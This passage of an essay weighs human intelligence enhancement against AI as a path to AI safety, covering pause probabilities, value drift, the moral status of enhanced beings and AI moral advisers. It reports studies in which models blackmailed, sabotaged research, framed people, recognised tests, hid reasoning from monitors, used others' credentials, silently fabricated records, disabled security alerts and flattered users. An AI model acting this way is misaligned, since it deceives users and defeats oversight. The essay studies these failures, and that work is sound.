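| 2% | 34 years | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 percentage points |
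| 30% | 2 years | less than 0.0001 percentage points |

The benefit almost disappears for someone who is sure that AI will arrive very soon, but few people should be that sure. Someone who gave an 80% probability to the bottom row and 20% to the top row would still expect a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from the less likely case. This is a good argument for spending some money on enhancement even if AI will probably come first, but it assumes enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one in ten chance of success, the reduction would be 0.16 points, and money spent on alignment or a treaty today might achieve more.

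The same formula shows why a halt has to come first. If the yearly chance of superhuman AI being built is 30%, humanity's chance of reaching year 40 without it is less than one in a million. If a treaty held the yearly chance at 2%, humanity's chance of getting there would be about 45%.

Benson-Tilsen expects that governments could stop large AI training runs but probably not theoretical work, so the danger would slowly return even after a successful halt. He compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing water out of a boat without repairing the hull. If enhancement is the only long-term solution, having it ready a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

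A method that worked on adults would avoid most of the delay, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to develop one if it had Manhattan Project-scale funding. Without that much funding, he doubts that developing an adult method would be faster. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people who already carry different genes, but nobody has comparable data on changing adult brains. Each experiment might take months or years, animals can't show whether a treatment raises human intelligence, and adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. His caution is consistent with the drug trials, in which the average gain was equivalent to about 3 IQ points at most.

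In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks plans should allow for that possibility but shouldn't fail if automation takes longer. Human enhancement is useful only if automation does take longer. Enhancement makes sense as a small part of a larger programme, but not as a reason to postpone action on AI.

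### If machines can do the research

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI made more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than had been made in the previous decade. Rodriguez mentions one problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years before AI helped settle it. These results weaken Benson-Tilsen's claim that models mainly reproduce what people have shown them, since nobody had shown them these proofs. They also weaken the case for enhancement, which rests partly on a shortage of brilliant researchers. AI can now supply some of that brilliance, and a company can run thousands of copies without waiting 25 years.

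OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are only stated preferences, but they suggest the agents already replace a lot of human labour.

Smarter humans might still be useful for their judgement. A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, which also makes it easy to reward a model for correct proofs, but no such test can confirm that a superhuman AI will remain safe. AI models' weaknesses also lie in areas where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a skill that resembles part of alignment researchers' work.

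This could make human judgement more valuable. Suppose an alignment project needs 80 years of technical work and 20 years of judgement, and each step has to wait for the one before. Doubling the speed of judgement would shorten the project from 100 years to 90. If machines did the technical work almost instantly, the same improvement would halve the remaining time, from 20 years to 10.

Enhancement would probably improve the wrong ability, because scientists know how to select for IQ, and IQ tests consist largely of puzzles with checkable answers, the kind of problem that machines are learning to solve fastest. Higher IQ may well improve judgement too, but the case for enhancement now depends on how much. It is also uncertain how long machines will remain worse at judgement. According to OpenAI's figures, the gap is already closing, and the enhanced children are not yet born.

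People also have to supervise AI. Paul Christiano predicts that humans will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. A person with 30 or 50 more IQ points could follow more of it and might catch a deception that others missed. But no one could read all the work of a million fast AI agents, so enhanced supervisors would still need AI to choose what they review.

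This comparison would change if governments froze AI at its present level. People could keep using existing models, and the gap in judgement might last long enough for enhanced humans to fill it. The models could also speed up research on the biology of enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But anyone secretly working on superhuman AI could use them too, which would make the freeze harder to maintain. And if existing models were already helping to cure diseases, the hope of abundance would become a better argument for stopping AI where it is than for enhancing people.

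### How much reasoning about strategy can settle

Strategic arguments can rule out some plans without a trial. For example, a child born in 2028 will be too young to make an AI safe in 2030. These arguments can also show what a plan depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a lasting halt, a 50% chance that strong enhancement works, a 50% chance that enough enhanced people choose to work on alignment, a 30% chance that they solve it, and a 70% chance that developers adopt their solution. If each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the whole plan has about a 0.5% chance of working. These numbers are invented, and a halt would be valuable even if every later step failed. But the example illustrates how enhancement could fully succeed biologically and still contribute almost nothing to safety.

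Strategic reasoning can't measure the effects of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen lists many ways enhancement could speed up good and bad projects, but he doesn't claim to know how large each effect would be, and one large effect may matter more than many small ones. He, Yudkowsky and Soares also share the premise that unaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. Someone who considers that unlikely would have much less reason to accept the social risks of enhancement as a way to reduce the risk from AI.

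Researchers could answer some of these questions with ordinary data. They could count how many of the past decade's highest-scoring mathematics students went into capability research and how many into alignment, or test whether people with higher IQs are better at recognizing when their own ideas are wrong. Either result would be more informative than another list of possible effects. However, it would describe only people within today's range of ability, while the plan relies on people beyond it.

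## Human and machine intelligence compared in trustworthiness and worth

The hope that enhanced researchers could solve alignment depends on it being safer to make people smarter than to make machines smarter. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned" in ways machines don't. People share basic motivations and values, can usually follow one another's reasoning, and seem to have some chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

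### Whether humans come pre-aligned

This view clearly has some merit. An employer who suspects an accountant of theft knows what greed and fear of exposure feel like, and can look for the usual signs. The developers of an AI system adjust billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, without writing its goals down anywhere, and no one can easily read its goals from those numbers.

But the motives people share include ambition, revenge and loyalty to their own side. Anyone who fears a machine far cleverer than any human should also worry about an equally clever person with an ordinary appetite for status and power. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. They think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. That record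 is also a reason to worry about enhanced people, since their preferences are human to begin with. Familiar motives make people easier to predict, but this helps only if others are strong enough to stop them.

A defender of the pre-aligned claim can reply that a kind person cares about others, whereas a chatbot may only have learned to produce text that people approve of. Greater intelligence would make the kind person better at helping, but it might lead the chatbot to do something nobody wanted, because helping was never its aim.

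This contrast is less clear than it was ten years ago, because today's models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that models now understand human values "fairly innately". David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour is the default in AI assistants, and the company says it wouldn't know how to train any other kind.

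In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), compared what Claude 3 Opus, an older model, and a median human would each want if they knew more and thought better. He called the choice between them close and said he would probably pick Claude, but he remains very worried about future models.

Understanding human values doesn't guarantee acting on them, as con men show. A model's good behaviour can also depend on which character it is playing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a fictional scenario more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Being called by a different name wouldn't make an honest person dishonest, but the researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do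 in science fiction.

The claim that people can understand each other also weakens as the gap in intelligence between them grows. Benson-Tilsen warns in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that society has no experience of extremely intelligent people, so it would be worse at noticing when they were lying, mistaken or overconfident. It would also find it harder to teach them its values or punish them. They might overrate their own judgement because they were the cleverest people around, and everyone else might overrate it too.

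AI has a similar problem. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but this misses any reasoning a model doesn't write out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity directly, because they can record every number in an AI system as it works. They have no comparable access to a living brain. A machine may be stranger than an enhanced person but easier to inspect, provided researchers learn to interpret these recordings.

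Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance altruists first may not be practical. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he considers restricting access largely unworkable and ethically fraught. The first users might then be unusually reckless, selfish or scornful of rules, since more cautious people would hold back. In the survey of German speakers, people with darker personalities were somewhat keener on enhancement, which weakly supports this worry. Children wouldn't choose enhancement for themselves, but their parents might press them into a cause, or other people might persecute them and make them bitter.

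### Value drift

Even a carefully chosen altruist might not stay altruistic. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about, caused by a change in its abilities or circumstances. The treatment might dull an emotion as a side effect. A person who thinks much faster than her friends might lose interest in them, and then in people like them. Or she might discover that she can get away with things she had never seriously considered.

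Arguments can change values too. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection resembles the pill, because it gave people whatever values helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

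Different versions of the argument would change values in very different ways. One version undermines selfishness but not impartial benevolence. Another undermines the desire for retribution, and the most ambitious undermine every value people have. Dale and Saad worry that an AI might change its values in response to such an argument even if the argument is wrong. An enhanced philosopher might do the same. Most people who encounter a clever argument for abandoning morality don't act on it, which protects everyone else, but someone with great confidence in her own reasoning might.

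Raising intelligence slowly, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, gives other people time to notice a change in values, but it doesn't prevent one. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the difficulty in 2012 with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that made him want to murder people. But he might accept a million to take a pill that made him 1% less reluctant to murder, and give the money to charity. He would then be slightly less opposed to murder when someone offered him a second pill, and less opposed still when someone offered him a third.

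A series of small enhancements could work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20 steps preserves 98% of a person's concern for others, and that her supervisors accept any loss under 5%. If they compare her only with how she was before the latest step, she passes every time, but after all 20 steps she has about 67% of her original concern (0.98^20). If they compared her with her original self, they would find a loss of more than 5% at the third step.

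Some changes in values are improvements, as when people who grow up among bigots later reject bigotry. But if a much cleverer person's values changed, others would have to judge whether she had gained moral insight or lost her conscience, and they might not be able to follow her reasons.

The risk probably depends on the method of enhancement. An embryo chosen for a favourable mixture of existing genes grows up with a human brain and a human childhood. A computer emulation of a brain would carry much more risk, because programmers would have to use trial and error to fill in whatever they didn't understand.

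### How well machines learn to behave

AI systems also change with training, and developers can measure some of the results. In earlier tests, models facing a fictional ethical dilemma sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues worked on this failure, mostly using older models, whose training data could not have included accounts of the tests.

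Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This set brought misbehaviour close to zero, matching the best of the more direct training with about a 28th as much text.

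Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) also helped, although neither resembled the tests. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. This is encouraging evidence against value drift, at least for models of that generation.

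The same experiments show that a good test score can be misleading. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

By December 2026, alignment training still often generalized poorly, according to Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic. He wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now spends more of its time investigating misconduct by AI models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests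 that developers can't yet rely on this, which matters because a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

Nobody has comparable figures for people. Parents and teachers also find that a child who has learned to behave in class may not behave in the street, and that explaining the reasons helps. But people have thousands of years of experience raising children and seeing how they turn out, though none of it includes anyone with an IQ of 195.

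### Enhanced people and AI systems side by side

| | Enhanced people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | About 25 years from embryo to adult researcher | New models within months |
| Number of copies | None, since even identical twins grow up differently | Thousands or more, with the same flaws |
| Ease of testing | Slow, and few situations can be repeated | Fast and repeatable, but models may notice the test |
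| Reversibility | A drug wears off, but genetic changes are permanent | Developers can retrain or withdraw a model they still control |
| Legal accountability | Courts can punish the person | Courts can punish only the people and companies responsible |

Children grow up slowly, which is an advantage for safety but also the main weakness of enhancement as an answer to AI. Parents, teachers and friends would have two decades to notice if something was wrong with an enhanced child, whereas a company may replace an AI model before anyone has understood it.

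A group of AI copies can be either safer or more dangerous than a group of people. Suppose that each independently raised person has a 1% chance of being treacherous, and that an AI model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy treacherous. The chance of at least one traitor is about 63% among 100 people and 1% among 100 copies. But the chance that all 100 are traitors is practically zero for the people and still 1% for the copies. The copies would therefore be safer if a single traitor could release a virus, while the people would be safer if one honest member could raise the alarm. Benson-Tilsen fears that an early generation of enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and check one another less. They would then lose some of the safety that comes from differing from one another.

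A machine's trustworthiness is easier to test than a person's, at least in theory. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, provided that the trials resemble real use. Nobody could test an enhanced researcher this way, because it would mean tempting her 10,000 times and erasing her memory after each trial.

The weak point of these trials is that they may not resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models are getting better at spotting artificial details, so newer models may recognize tests that earlier ones did not. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. The test scores still helped to predict which models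 would behave better in practice.

OpenAI also monitors its models at work and uses other AI agents to provoke them into misbehaving. This has uncovered models that used other people's credentials and models that made up records to replace lost data without telling anyone, a failure that is also common among people. In another case, an agent turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A human employee would be unlikely to misunderstand the instruction that way.

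The law currently relies more on people's fear of punishment than on their goodness. An enhanced scientist can lose her job, reputation and freedom, while an AI system has no career or family to protect. The threat of these losses deters people only while others can catch them, so it would work less well on someone who could outwit the police. Developers can at least switch off an AI system, unless someone else has obtained a copy.

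None of these differences makes either kind of mind safer in general. Enhanced people are probably easier to trust while they remain close to the normal human range. Developers can test and correct machines more easily than people, but the systems they are working on change every few months.

### What intelligence is worth when machines have more

So far the comparison has been about intelligence as a tool. A patient who needs a new antibiotic doesn't mind whether a clever chemist or a computer discovers it. But most people also value thinking as part of a good life. They enjoy understanding things and are proud of solving problems themselves.

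Human intelligence loses value as a tool when machines do the same work better and more cheaply, much as physical strength did when builders got cranes. It keeps some value because the machines may fail or be banned.

The value of thinking as part of a life is less threatened by machines that think better. Cars have been faster than runners for over a century, and people still run marathons. The mathematicians who worked on the problem that AI helped settle after 87 years can no longer be the first to solve it, but they can still enjoy understanding the solution.

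When AI overtook humans at the board game Go, players lost the chance to be the best but could learn from the machines. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". For him, much of the value of playing had depended on being the best. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 and found that human players made better and more original decisions after AI surpassed them.

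### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar uses a similar distinction to argue against radical enhancement, which he defines as improving people's important abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement and agrees that greater ability usually produces better results. But he denies that greater ability always makes a life better, because much of what people value depends on human limits.

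For example, amateur marathon runners can admire a champion because they know what the last few miles feel like and can imagine running them faster. Someone with redesigned legs who finished in ten minutes would impress them more in the way a fast vehicle does than in the way an athlete does. Agar thinks that radical cognitive enhancement would likewise cut people off from the stories, friendships and achievements that now matter to them. When only the results matter, people can often use external tools to get them without changing themselves.

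He also fears that enhancement could threaten a person's identity. People remain themselves partly because their memories still mean something to them. If a woman's intelligence rose so far that her marriage and life's work seemed as trivial as the games she played at three, this value drift might leave her little reason to regard the enhanced person as her own future self.

One objection to Agar is that three-year-olds also lose interest in their games as they grow up, and few adults regret it. Enhanced people might find new friendships and forms of art that ordinary people can't appreciate, just as Bostrom and Ord's Australopithecus tribe couldn't foresee music. Agar can answer that a person may reasonably care about the life she already has, but this works better for an adult than for an embryo, which has no marriage or life's work to lose.

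Agar's objection also doesn't apply to some large gains in intelligence. An average person who gained 50 IQ points would reach 150, which some people already have, and so wouldn't be radically enhanced in his sense. Someone who started at 145 might be, and this is roughly the kind of enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind when they hope for researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein.

### Whether enhanced beings could matter more

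If enhanced people became very different, they might claim a higher moral status, meaning their interests and rights would count for more than other people's. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that they would be unlikely to have such a status. He treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to moral reasons has crossed it, and further ability doesn't raise their status. Einstein understood physics better than his neighbours but had no stronger right to life. Buchanan thinks anyone who believes in a status above that of persons should say what capacity would give someone it, and that nobody has given a convincing answer.

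Agar replied in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013) that our failure to imagine such a capacity proves little. Most people think that a stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more. The mouse can't imagine what gives people their higher status, and there may likewise be a fourth level that people can't imagine.

He concludes that creating such beings would be wrong. Most people would sacrifice an innocent person only in an extreme emergency, but they allow experiments on mice for much smaller benefits. Beings with higher status might be entitled to treat ordinary people similarly. Douglas answered in 2013 that ordinary people might lose some protection but the new beings would have more, so the overall distribution of protection might be no worse.

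Buchanan's view is more reasonable to believe now, because three levels are very few from which to predict a fourth, and existing differences in intelligence don't seem to create differences in status. But the danger Agar describes could arise even if he is wrong. Enhanced people who merely believed that they mattered more could use that belief to justify harming everyone else, as aristocrats and colonial rulers have done. Buchanan himself recognises that a society run by enhanced people might require more competence for full rights and treat ordinary adults rather like children.

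Neither argument requires the superior being to be biological, and several philosophers have extended this reasoning to machines. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that an AI would deserve the same moral consideration as a human unless there were some relevant difference, and that being made of silicon isn't one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom considered machines that might have a higher moral status than humans, and machines that could get far more wellbeing from the same resources.

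These arguments apply only if machines can have interests of their own, for example because they are conscious. Intelligence alone doesn't show that they do, since a chess program can beat every human player without caring whether it wins. Enhanced people would certainly have experiences and rights, while philosophers disagree about whether any AI system does.

If AI systems had the same status as people and each copy could vote, anyone who could afford a million copies could outvote a large city. Equal status would also conflict with some of the measures that make AI safer. Developers can test a model thousands of times, rewrite its values and delete it, all of which would be monstrous to do to a person. Dale and Saad note that aligning AI systems might violate their moral rights, if they have any.

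### AI as a moral adviser

AI might also help people become morally better themselves, through conversation instead of drugs. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed one version in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They start from the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and applies the same principles every time. No human can meet this standard, but software might come closer because it doesn't get tired or take offence.

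Their adviser would work from the user's own principles. Suppose a man wants to reduce animal suffering, cut his carbon emissions and support local farmers, in that order. The adviser would collect information about the food on sale, recommend a meal and point out when his choices contradicted his aims. He could still ignore it. Letting users choose the principles avoids the question of whose morality the machine should enforce, but it creates a serious safety problem, because a fanatic could enter his own principles and receive consistent advice on following them. If the developers block some principles to prevent this, they take on some of the power over other people that worried Sparrow.

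Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) objected that Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal leaves users too passive, because the software does the moral reasoning once they have supplied their values. They suggested a Socratic assistant that mainly asks questions, so that users have to reach their own conclusions. It might ask a user what she means by "fair", whether her facts are right, and whether she would accept her own argument in the other person's position. Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) preferred several AI mentors from different moral traditions, so that users would learn from their disagreements.

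Chatbots now give moral advice without following either design, and experiments show that this advice influences people. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers when they repeatedly asked whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of its arguments, either for or against the sacrifice. People's judgements moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

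In a 2025 experiment, the three researchers found that people followed the chatbot's advice just as readily when it gave no reasons. Participants responded to a human moral adviser in the same way, so the problem may be that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This weakens Sparrow's contrast between persuasion and drugs, because although a chatbot uses language and its users can argue with it, they may simply accept its verdict.

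Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings measure the advice's reputation rather than its moral quality. In the same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse the advice.

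Flattery may be a bigger problem than inconsistency. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by how often people return may therefore end up selling one that makes its users morally worse.

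A model can challenge a user's beliefs instead of flattering them. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a version of GPT-4 that answered their evidence point by point. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. If Harris is right that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, a model that answers those beliefs with facts might reduce it without altering anyone's brain chemistry. But the model argued against the theories because the researchers had instructed it to, and someone else could instruct it to promote one.

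Even an excellent adviser could leave people worse at judging for themselves. This may have happened to doctors in Poland who used AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. The result also may not apply to moral decisions, such as whether to report a friend's crime, because spotting a growth is a simpler task.

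Moral dependence on a machine adviser would be hard to notice, because nobody keeps a record of the wrongs a person fails to see. It would matter most in an emergency when the adviser was unavailable, or after someone had tampered with the adviser. Researchers could test for dependence by letting people use an adviser for six months, then asking them to judge unfamiliar cases alone. If Lara and Deckers are right, people who had answered a machine's questions should do better than people who had received its verdicts.
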